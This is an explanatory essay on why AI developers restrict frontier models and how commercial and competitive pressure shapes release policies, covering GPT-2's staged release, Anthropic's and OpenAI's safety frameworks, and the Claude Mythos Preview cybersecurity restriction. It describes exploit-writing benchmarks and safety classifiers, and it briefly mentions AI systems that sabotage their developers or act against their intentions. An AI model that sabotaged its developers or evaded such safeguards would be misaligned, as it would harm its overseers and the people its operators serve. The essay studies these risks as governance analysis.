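# Commercial access to restricted frontier AI models and the competitive pressure to release them

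## Why developers hold models back and who wants them sooner

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Only a few companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and they usually sell access to each new model as widely as they can. Occasionally, a developer decides that a new model is too dangerous to sell to everyone, and either keeps it inside the company or sells it only to approved customers. In 2026 the main worry was computer security, since a model that can help a bank find flaws in its software can also help a thief find them. A developer that restricts a model faces pressure to release it. Large companies want the model before their competitors get it, investors want the revenue it would bring, and rival developers may be weeks away from launching something similar.

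### What a developer can take back

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), by Irene Solaiman, describes six steps from fully closed to fully open systems. The steps differ most in what the developer can undo after release. Four positions on this range are enough to describe the 2026 cases.

| Release choice | Who can use the model | What the developer can take back |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only (a research model) | Staff of the company that built it | Everything, unless someone steals or leaks the files |
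| Approved customers (a restricted model) | Outside customers whom the developer, or a government, has approved | Access, customer by customer, though not what a customer has already made or learned with the model |
| General release behind safety classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers and block dangerous ones | Any paying customer or member of the public | Access, for one user or for all; the developer can also tighten the classifiers later |
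| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the model's files | Nothing, because the copies stay where they are |

The two middle rows work because the model runs on computers that the developer controls, and customers only send it requests. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits the researcher Toby Shevlane with the term "structured access" for this arrangement, which lets the developer enforce rules of use, watch for breaches and revoke access. For example, OpenAI (2024) told a US government agency that it had worked with Microsoft to catch state-backed hackers using two of its models and disrupt their operations. If the hackers had had the model files, they could have run the models on their own machines without contacting OpenAI.

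A developer can withdraw a model at any scale, but doing so becomes more disruptive as the number of users grows. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide after the US government ordered it to keep foreign nationals from using them. NDTV's *Trump Tightens Grip On AI, Asks OpenAI To Limit GPT-5.6 Release* quotes Anthropic's objection that this meant recalling a product in the hands of hundreds of millions of people.

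A developer can also fall into two rows. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes Fable 5 as the public version, with safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology, and Mythos 5 as the version with some safeguards lifted for a small group of defenders. "Approved customers" can also be a large group. OpenAI's trusted access programme gives vetted users a less restricted model than the public gets, and *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to extend it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

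Model weights sometimes become public before the developer intends. Stability AI launched its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022 and planned to publish the weights later, but somebody leaked them 12 days after the launch.

### The case for releasing in stages

Staged release means making a model available to a few users first and to more as safeguards or defences improve. The main argument for it is that defenders have more work to do than attackers. An attacker who finds a flaw in a program can strike as soon as they have written code to exploit it. A defender who finds the same flaw has to write a patch, test that it breaks nothing else, ship it, and wait for customers to install it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) starts from this difference. If a laboratory gives both sides a better model on the same day, both work faster, but the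 defender still has more to do. Withholding the model from both changes nothing, so only early access for defenders gives them an advantage.

That gap helps only if the chosen defenders have their protection running (T_P) before skilled attackers get a comparable model by another route (T_S) and before the public release date (τ). *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) expresses this condition as T_P < min(T_S, τ).

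Restricting a model also delays everyone without access, and it may delay defenders longer than skilled attackers. A state agency can try to steal the model's files or buy access through an intermediary, while a volunteer who maintains free software usually cannot. In Commey's baseline, which uses assumed figures, skilled attackers find a substitute after about 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders after about 1.43. Commey does not conclude from this that developers should release their models openly. Casual criminals have hardly any other way to get such a model, so open release would give them almost its full benefit, and nobody could recall the copies.

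The best evidence on real defenders comes from Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic has given selected organisations its Mythos models for defensive security work since April 2026. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares the large US firms in the programme with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. Relative to the Chinese firms, the US firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, against a starting rate of 1.4%.

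That last figure overstates the improvement. The number of exploited flaws did not change, so the share fell by more than half only because disclosures more than doubled. Mosk's data support the more modest claim that publishing many more flaws did not give attackers new opportunities. Anthropic also picked the participating firms, and Mosk could not observe whether users installed the patches.

Repairs went more slowly in open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from late May, estimated that the company had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) found the data suspicious and objected that Anthropic would not release the details. The number of patches was low partly because the customary 90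 days for repairing a flaw before it becomes public had barely begun. Even so, a few months' warning helps Microsoft much more than it helps an unpaid maintainer with a backlog of reports.

A second justification for staged release is that the developer learns from limited use. OpenAI argued in a 2024 comment that no amount of laboratory testing predicts all the ways people will use or abuse a model. This argument is weaker for a model sold only to vetted firms, because they are not the ones who will try to abuse it. Anthropic's April 2026 plan partly accounted for this by first trying out new safeguards on a less dangerous model that the public could use, according to the announcement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

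### GPT-2 in 2019

The standard early example is GPT-2, a language model that is tiny by today's standards. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), but when OpenAI announced it in February 2019, the company published only a version about a twelfth of that size. It also withheld the training data and training code. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI explained that people might use the full model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale, such as fake news and spam. It conceded that other researchers could reproduce the work, but said it wanted to limit how many could do so at first and give the field time for discussion.

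OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August, and the full model in November, nine months after the announcement. Meanwhile, outside partners studied the unreleased versions. A team at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next size down. The small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, which was a reason against release.

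It is hard to say whether the delay protected anyone. OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse by November, but Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) had mostly monitored public forums, and they admitted in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that state-backed groups are hard to observe. The lack of evidence could mean that the delay worked or that the danger was never large. Many researchers took the second view from the start. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, recorded a largely negative reaction among academics in the field, including the charge that OpenAI was holding the model back to attract media attention. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) found opinion split over whether the delay was a smart precaution or a publicity stunt.

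Meanwhile, other groups were catching up. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Some also held back their largest models, but two students at Brown University published theirs, partly to show that GPT-2 could be replicated. By November others had released models larger than GPT-2, but OpenAI kept to its original plan to give the field one complete trial of staged release.

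OpenAI did not sell access to GPT-2, but in June 2020 it offered the model's successor, GPT-3, to approved customers through an API. An API lets customers' programs send requests to a model that stays on OpenAI's machines. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not publishing the model's files: selling access would help pay for its research, the model was too large for most people to run, and hosted access made it easier to respond to misuse. From then on, hosted access gave OpenAI both control and revenue, so outsiders could no longer infer its motive from the decision to withhold the files.

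### Customers, investors and the computing bill

A company may want a frontier model early because its competitors do not have it. A law firm or software company that gets a better model three months before anyone else can do more work, or do it more cheaply, during that time. Other companies want early access to protect themselves. Anthropic warned in May 2026 that many developers would soon have models as capable as Mythos, and a company that believes this will want to search its own code for vulnerabilities before attackers do. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) makes the same point about countries, whose defenders fall behind if price or another state's export decision cuts them off. It adds that access can be revoked after it is granted. Developers can use revocation as a safeguard, but it makes the supply less reliable for customers.

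Both kinds of customer are asking for their own access rather than general release. A company that wants an edge over its competitors would lose that edge once everyone could buy the model, so after it gets access, it has some reason to favor the restriction.

Investors want growth and evidence that the company is technically ahead. Anthropic's prospectus (S-1), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, showed plenty of growth when it was published in October 2026. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. A group of customers that had spent $100 a year earlier was now spending about $900. Investors who buy shares on those figures expect the growth to continue. But a restricted model can still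 be evidence of a technical lead. Willison, who thought Anthropic's caution was justified, remarked that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz.

A developer's bills do not shrink when it holds a model back. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026, with less than a third of it for serving customers. Most of the rest went on training, research and the company's own use of its models. Anthropic had also signed contracts for roughly $800 billion of further capacity. Once delivered, the five largest would cost about $103 billion a year on average, more than twice Anthropic's annualized revenue that spring. Some of the agreements are conditional, so the final sum may be lower. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions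 in compute*, contrasts these obligations with customers' freedom to leave at any time.

Serving a customer is cheap by comparison. Anthropic kept an estimated 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, so most of the revenue it forgoes by restricting a model would have gone towards its fixed costs. But according to the prospectus, demand also consistently exceeded the company's computing capacity. A developer in that position gives up less by restricting a model, since it could not have served everyone anyway, and it has a reason unrelated to safety for doing so.

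### Telling the pressures apart

"Commercial pressure" can mean that customers are asking for access, that investors are asking for returns, or that a rival is about to launch first. A developer can satisfy customers by adding them to the approved list. It can satisfy investors with revenue from any source, including older models and high prices for the restricted one, but neither step relieves the pressure from a rival's launch.

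Commey writes a laboratory's private payoff as U = π − χJ, where π is its profit under a given release policy, J is the harm that society suffers under that policy, and χ is the share of the harm that the laboratory takes into account. Customers and investors influence π. A rival's launch also lowers π by taking sales, and once attackers can use a similar model from somewhere else, holding one's own back prevents less harm. Solaiman and colleagues noted in 2019 that the effect of one laboratory's decision often depends on what the others publish. A developer that releases after a rival therefore has both a commercial reason and a respectable safety reason for doing so, and will naturally cite the safety reason.

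Judging each case requires asking what the developer had promised, who pressed it, what it then did, and what else could explain that. The promise may appear in a launch announcement or in a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what safeguards each requires. Pressure explains little unless it came before the decision. Other explanations include publicity, a shortage of computing capacity, a government order and, most awkwardly, real improvements in safeguards. Fable 5 reached the public less than three months after Anthropic had judged that no existing safeguards were good enough for a model of its class. That timing is equally consistent with Anthropic giving way to the market and with it finishing its safeguards and doing what it had said it would do.

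## Safety policies that depend on what rivals do

Between September 2023 and July 2026, Anthropic published nine versions of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In the first, it refused to treat other companies' dangerous models as a reason to weaken its own safeguards. By the ninth, its firmest commitments to delay a model applied only under certain conditions involving competitors. OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its own framework in 2025. The wording matters for the release decisions of 2026 because a developer with weaker commitments can respond to a rival's launch with less risk of breaking them.

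### Anthropic's promise to pause

Version 1.0, which took effect on 19 September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) based loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous biological materials (Anthropic 2023). Anthropic placed its own models at ASL-2, meaning that they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but added little to what a person could find with a search engine. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

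Each level came with requirements. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to secure its systems against theft by criminals and other non-state attackers. Leading experts then had to try and fail to extract dangerous information from the model before anyone could use it. If Anthropic became able to build stronger models before it could meet these requirements, it would pause training or delay release. It would test for warning signs after every fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure of training effort that counts better methods as well as more computing) and at least every three months.

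The policy already allowed Anthropic to sell a dangerous capability to a small group of vetted users with a legitimate need for it, such as cancer researchers who needed a model's biology skills that others might misuse.

Anthropic's policy allowed a model's level to fall if society's defences improved or if dangerous information became easier to find elsewhere, but a footnote excluded information available from other companies' language models. Anthropic explained that counting it could start a race to the bottom. The policy had one exception, for an extreme emergency in which "a clearly bad actor (such as a rogue state)" was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. A commercial rival with a good product and mediocre safeguards would not have met that condition. In such an emergency, Anthropic would consult governments and, as far as possible, explain its actions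 publicly.

In 2023, Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause during which customers would keep the models they already had. That promise is harder to keep now that the company has large computing contracts to pay for.

### The first competitor clauses

In October 2024, sixteen months before a more widely reported revision, Anthropic added a footnote about rival developers to version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. It says that if another developer passes a danger threshold, or is "on track to imminently pass" one, without equivalent safeguards and so poses a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards, since its model would add little to the risk. If it did so, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to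 regulate.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) has the same footnote. Anthropic still judged whether a model was dangerous by comparing it with the online resources of 2023, so a rival's new model could not make Anthropic's look harmless. But the rival could now change how much protection Anthropic required. The company's changelog describes the most notable changes in version 2.0 at some length but omits this one.

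OpenAI put its clause in a separate section, "Marginal risk", in version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025. The framework tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities. A model rated High in one of these could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model rated Critical could create a new kind of threat, and OpenAI needs safeguards during its development.

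The clause applies if another frontier developer develops or releases a High or Critical system without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then adjust the safeguards it requires for that capability, provided that it

- judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the change
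- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's footnote in two respects. Anthropic could act on a forecast of what a rival would do, whereas OpenAI has to wait until the rival has done it. OpenAI also has to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, which Anthropic did not require of itself. OpenAI's framework covers systems that a rival has developed but not released, although the public summary, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, mentions only released ones. It is difficult to see how OpenAI could rigorously confirm the safeguards on a model that no outsider can use.

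Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. Another passage in the framework attracted less attention but may matter more. When OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models. OpenAI did not attach the three conditions to that judgement, so a rival's weak safeguards could influence a release decision without OpenAI announcing any adjustment.

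According to Anthropic, Google DeepMind adopted a broadly similar framework within months of the first version of Anthropic's. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Google DeepMind's chief executive has since expressed concern that no AI company can slow down alone without action from regulators. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote the same reasoning into their frameworks, but at Google DeepMind it is the chief executive's opinion and not a term of the framework.

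### The February 2026 revision

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the promise to pause regardless of what others did. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in a post that day.

Anthropic had found it hard to tell when a model crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests did not establish that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Governments had also moved slowly, and political attention had shifted to competitiveness and growth. Finally, a company acting alone might be unable to meet the requirements for the higher levels. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that protection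 against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

Only the second reason has much to do with competition, and then mainly through politics. The introduction to version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated 8 July 2026, more directly attributes the change to a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. An Anthropic executive told TIME, in a remark quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

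Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen". It dropped the commitment because it expected to face a careless rival, so nobody can know whether it would have kept the promise once that became difficult. However, Anthropic did reject an easier option as contrary to the spirit of the policy. It had never fully defined ASL-4 and ASL-5, and it could have defined them so loosely that any model would comply.

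Some readers doubted that Anthropic had made a unilateral promise in the first place. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, participants argued over whether earlier writing about "if-then" safety commitments had always assumed escape clauses. Anthropic's own early texts suggest that it did make such a promise. The 2023 footnote ruled out using competitors as an excuse. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic welcomed British government support for safety policies of this kind, described its own as one it was "unilaterally adopting", and called the pause perhaps its most notable part.

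In place of the old promise, Anthropic now publishes one list of measures it plans to take whatever others do and another of measures it thinks the whole industry would need to take to keep catastrophic risk low. It says it cannot commit to following the second list unilaterally. It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it does not treat as hard commitments, though it publicly grades its progress toward them.

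Anthropic may judge that AI systems like its own impose a high level of risk, but justify going ahead partly because rivals' models already pose that risk. Its Risk Report must then compare its capabilities and safeguards with theirs. When the argument about rivals plays a major role, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's mission, must both approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide. This procedure is a real check on the argument, although everyone who applies it belongs to the company or to a body attached to it.

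Some commitments to delay remain in an appendix. They apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost or that double the speed of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
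| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that its risks are contained | Delay until it matches or exceeds their overall reduction of risk |

The appendix omits the most likely situation, in which Anthropic is level with a rival whose safeguards are weak or unknown. Anthropic has made no commitment to delay in that case. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances it thought appropriate, and the July text adds that it would "strongly consider" doing so. But customers and investors can argue against a pause that is optional, which they could not do if it were required.

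The thresholds in the July version also leave out computer hacking. They cover chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that sabotage their developers or users, and automated research. In 2025 Anthropic had listed cyber operations as an ability to investigate and suggested phased release as one possible response. Its policy therefore set no limit for the hacking ability that led the company to restrict Mythos in April 2026. OpenAI's framework does have thresholds for hacking.

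### Does a lone pause achieve anything?

The argument for competitor clauses is strongest for deliberate misuse, because holding a model back prevents little harm once an attacker can use a rival model that is equally capable and less protected. OpenAI's requirement that it stay more protective than the rival fits this reasoning well.

The argument weakens if the second model is more capable than the first, because the attacker then has a reason to try it despite its safeguards. It also applies poorly to accidents, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. Every poorly controlled model adds its own chance of disaster, and a rival's carelessness does not make a developer's own model less likely to misbehave.

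One company's promise may also influence companies that did not make it. Anthropic credits its 2023 policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar ones, and says the policy also led its own staff to build better safeguards, which it activated for the relevant models in May 2025. This is some evidence that one company's restraint can make a difference, but it is limited because publishing a policy is far easier for a rival than stopping work, and no company has shown that a long pause would persuade others to join.

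The main argument against these clauses is that each developer can treat its rivals' conduct as releasing it from its own promise. Each developer also judges its rivals' safeguards while having a commercial interest in finding them inadequate. Whether this steadily weakens safeguards depends on the clauses' exact wording, and can be tested with a small example that uses invented numbers.

### Two developers with the same clause

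Suppose developers A and B rate safeguards from 0 to 10, and both have promised level 8. Each has a clause like OpenAI's that lets it lower its own requirement if a rival releases a dangerous model with weaker safeguards, as long as it stays one point above the rival.

The clause is fairly safe if measurement is accurate. While both developers stay at 8, neither can use it. If A breaks its promise and launches at 5, B may drop to 6. B is still the more careful of the two, so A cannot cite B as a reason to go lower, and the decline stops after B's response.

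Suppose each developer underestimates the other's safeguards by two points. This could happen even if both are honest, because a company knows all of its own protections but sees only some of its rival's. A launches at 8, as promised, but B rates the launch at 6.

| Launch | Actual level | Level as the rival sees it | Rival's next launch |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A's first | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| B's first | 7 | 5 | 6 |
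| A's second | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| B's second | 5 | 3 | 4 |

A's third launch has half the protection both companies originally promised, and each believes it has been the more careful one throughout. If *e* is the amount by which a developer underestimates its rival and *m* is the margin by which it must stay above that estimate, each launch lowers the level of protection by *e* − *m*, and the decline continues as long as *e* is larger than *m*. OpenAI's promise to share information about its safeguards could therefore do more good than the promise to stay ahead, because sharing information reduces the error.

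OpenAI's condition about overall risk could also stop the decline, depending on the baseline the developer uses. A developer that measured each change against the original promise would have to refuse at some point, because the full drop from 8 to 4 is large. If it compared each launch only with the one before, every step would look small. OpenAI's text does not specify the baseline.

The wording that Anthropic used from October 2024 until February 2026 can fail before anyone launches a weak model. Suppose A hears a rumour that B is about to release a model at level 4. Because the clause lets A act on forecasts and sets no minimum level, A may drop to 4 and launch first. If the rumour was false and B had intended to launch at 8, B now faces a real competitor at 4 and can invoke its own clause.

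Anthropic's 2026 appendix has a different weakness. Two equally advanced companies with highly capable models might each be prepared to meet a high standard if they had strong evidence that the other would. Without that evidence, neither has to delay, even though both would prefer to. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

Clauses of this kind work reasonably well when a competitor really is careless, because without them a company would lose business for very little gain in safety. But when two careful companies cannot inspect each other's safeguards, the clauses work badly. The written conditions are the same in both situations, and a company may have trouble telling which one it is in.

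### What companies have done, and what the law adds

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have invoked its clause publicly. Anthropic replaced its footnote without having used it, and in July 2026 still wrote that the situation it feared had not occurred. Invoking the footnote would have meant admitting that the company was lowering safeguards on a dangerous model. It was much less embarrassing to rewrite the policy in advance, which required the board's approval, consultation with the Trust and a published changelog.

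OpenAI came closest to a public test in August 2026, and it responded by adding safeguards. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for hacking in an unreleased model called Astra. OpenAI stopped the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Eleven days later, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (the training stage in which a model learns from rewards) on the latest models the company intended to release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

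Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its development over safety, and reports that the framework had committed it to a pause at the Critical threshold. The commitment seems to have influenced OpenAI, although a separate security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face had also pushed it to tighten its controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, and OpenAI released the model two days later with stronger protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). But less than four weeks passed between the first warning and the release. A company can keep a promise for that long without losing many customers, and nobody has yet seen what OpenAI would do if adequate safeguards took a year.

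OpenAI also announced in August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards across training and release. In 2025 it had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but when the model arrived, OpenAI was still planning changes to the rules for it.

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act now require developers of frontier models to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, traces these laws partly to voluntary frameworks like Anthropic's. A developer that drops its voluntary commitments under competitive pressure must still comply with the laws.

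On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to address its obligations under SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In it, OpenAI commits to hold back a model if the risk that remains after safeguards exceeds acceptable levels, unless it adds enough protection. OpenAI also commits to document why it considers the risk acceptable and to report its assessment. The framework has no clause that relaxes these requirements when a rival is careless.

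The law makes it harder for OpenAI to relax a safety standard quietly, but it does not ban the release of dangerous models, and it lets the company set much of the standard. OpenAI wrote the risk tiers itself and decides how much remaining risk is acceptable. It still bases its most serious safety decisions on the Preparedness Framework, which includes the competitor clause.

Unlike a competitor clause, a legal requirement can also raise costs for every developer it covers at once. OpenAI estimated in August that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the model use it monitored. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* called for California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor frontier models during training and testing. If California agrees, OpenAI's competitors there will have to monitor their models too, and OpenAI will have one fewer reason to cut back its own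 monitoring.

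## Claude Mythos Preview: a model sold only to selected organisations

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model it had built, but declined to sell it to the public. About 50 organisations could use it, and only for security work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the model, confirms in a footnote that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction. The policy set no limit for hacking ability, and Anthropic had judged the risk of catastrophe from the model to be low under it.

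No rule had imposed the restriction or determined when it would end. Anthropic gave safety as its reason, but several outsiders suspected that other reasons mattered at least as much.

### What the model could do

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model. According to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic did not train it specifically to hack, and its hacking ability came with general improvements in coding and reasoning. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February. Before giving them access, the company held a 24-hour review, its first of this kind, to check that the model would not damage internal systems.

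Anthropic compared the new model with Claude Opus 4.6, its best model until then. Some tests measured how well a model finds flaws, and others measured how well it writes exploits, which are programs that turn a flaw into a working attack.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reproducing known flaws in open-source software from a short description (CyberGym, 1,507 tasks) | 67% | 83% |
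| Writing working exploits for known flaws in the Firefox browser | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 in 250 attempts |
| Taking complete control of a fully patched open-source program (about 7,000 starting points) | 0 | 10 |

Mythos Preview improved on Opus 4.6 much more at writing exploits than at finding flaws. Opus 4.6 had found 112 genuine bugs in Firefox. Mozilla, which makes the browser, used Mythos Preview to find and patch 271, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*. The number of bugs found more than doubled, while the number of working exploits rose about ninetyfold. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, name the model's ability to write exploits as one of Anthropic's primary reasons for the limited release.

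Writing an exploit used to take rare skill, so most people who learned of a flaw couldn't use it in an attack. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit the next morning. A general release would therefore have enabled more people to attack, as well as helping those who already could.

The results have limits, most of which Anthropic disclosed. The Firefox test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that stops a hijacked web page from reaching the rest of the computer. Nearly all the successes in that test used the same two bugs, which Mozilla had already fixed. Outside testers found that the model could complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours. No earlier model had done this, but the network had no active defences. The model failed on a simulated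 industrial control system, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute, in its own tests, rated the model above all previously available ones but found it unreliable against well-defended networks.

Anthropic's largest claim was that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. This claim was also the hardest to check, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and Anthropic could not responsibly describe them. It instead published digital fingerprints of some of the reports it withheld, so that readers can later confirm it already had them in April.

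Anthropic also hired security contractors to review 198 of the model's reports. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases, and Carlini and colleagues extrapolated from this to estimate over a thousand additional critical flaws. The sample may overstate the model's accuracy, because Anthropic sent the contractors the bugs it considered most severe rather than a random selection.

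### Why approved customers got fewer safeguards

Carlini and colleagues expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. They compare it to fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge amounts of random input until it crashes. Security experts once worried that fuzzers would help attackers, and now rely on them to protect important software. But Carlini and colleagues think attackers might gain more at first if AI companies release such models carelessly.

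To sell a model of this kind widely, Anthropic wanted safety classifiers that could block its most dangerous answers. It already had classifiers that sorted requests into three categories:

- prohibited uses, such as making a computer worm
- high-risk uses that are occasionally legitimate, such as writing exploits
- common uses that could still do harm, such as searching for flaws.

For a public model, Anthropic planned to block the first category and most of the second. It blocked neither for approved customers, because a company testing its own defences may need a working exploit. The classifiers only monitored these customers' requests, so Anthropic relied on choosing trustworthy customers.

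### The terms of Project Glasswing

Anthropic named eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to scan their own code and open-source code, secure their devices, and try to break into their own systems to find weak points. They could not use it for ordinary business tasks. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the launch partners, and other banks soon asked for access.

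Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). At those prices, $100 million would buy 800 billion output tokens. The offer was small compared with Anthropic's sales, which were running at $19 billion a year by early March, or about $100 million every two days.

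The company also donated $4 million to open-source security, with $2.5 million going to two projects through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. It therefore offered 25 times as much for using the model as it donated to the open-source maintainers who would have to deal with the results. This imbalance may have contributed to the backlog of unpatched reports that maintainers faced by late May.

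Glasswing was also the start of a commercial product, although the credits made it look like a charitable project. Participants could buy access directly from Anthropic or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which were all launch partners.

Anthropic had promised to report on the results within 90 days and did so in about seven weeks. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, repeated the main finding that the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. This figure does not show how many of the flaws the partners had fixed. The company then added about 150 organisations. In October it made Glasswing part of a larger programme with three levels of access, for which security professionals can apply.

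### Five explanations for the restriction

*Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) reports that Anthropic has said safety was its only motive for limiting the release. Critics have suggested four others: a shortage of computing capacity, publicity, protection against copying, and the value of exclusivity to large customers. A company can have several motives at once, and each of these five would explain a limited release in April, but they differ more in what they predict would happen afterwards.

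| Explanation | When the restriction should end |
|---|---|
| Danger | When Anthropic can block the dangerous uses, or when similar models are available elsewhere |
| Too little computing capacity | When new capacity arrives or the model becomes cheaper to run |
| Publicity | Soon after the announcement has attracted attention, whether or not anything has become safer |
| Protection against copying | When Anthropic can detect and block copying, or when rivals have caught up |
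| Exclusivity for large customers | As late as possible, since general release would destroy what those customers paid for |

Anthropic said in April that it would not release Mythos Preview to the public, and it never did. On 9 June it instead released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to approved customers. The two share one underlying model, but Axios reports that Fable 5 routes certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Opus 4.8.

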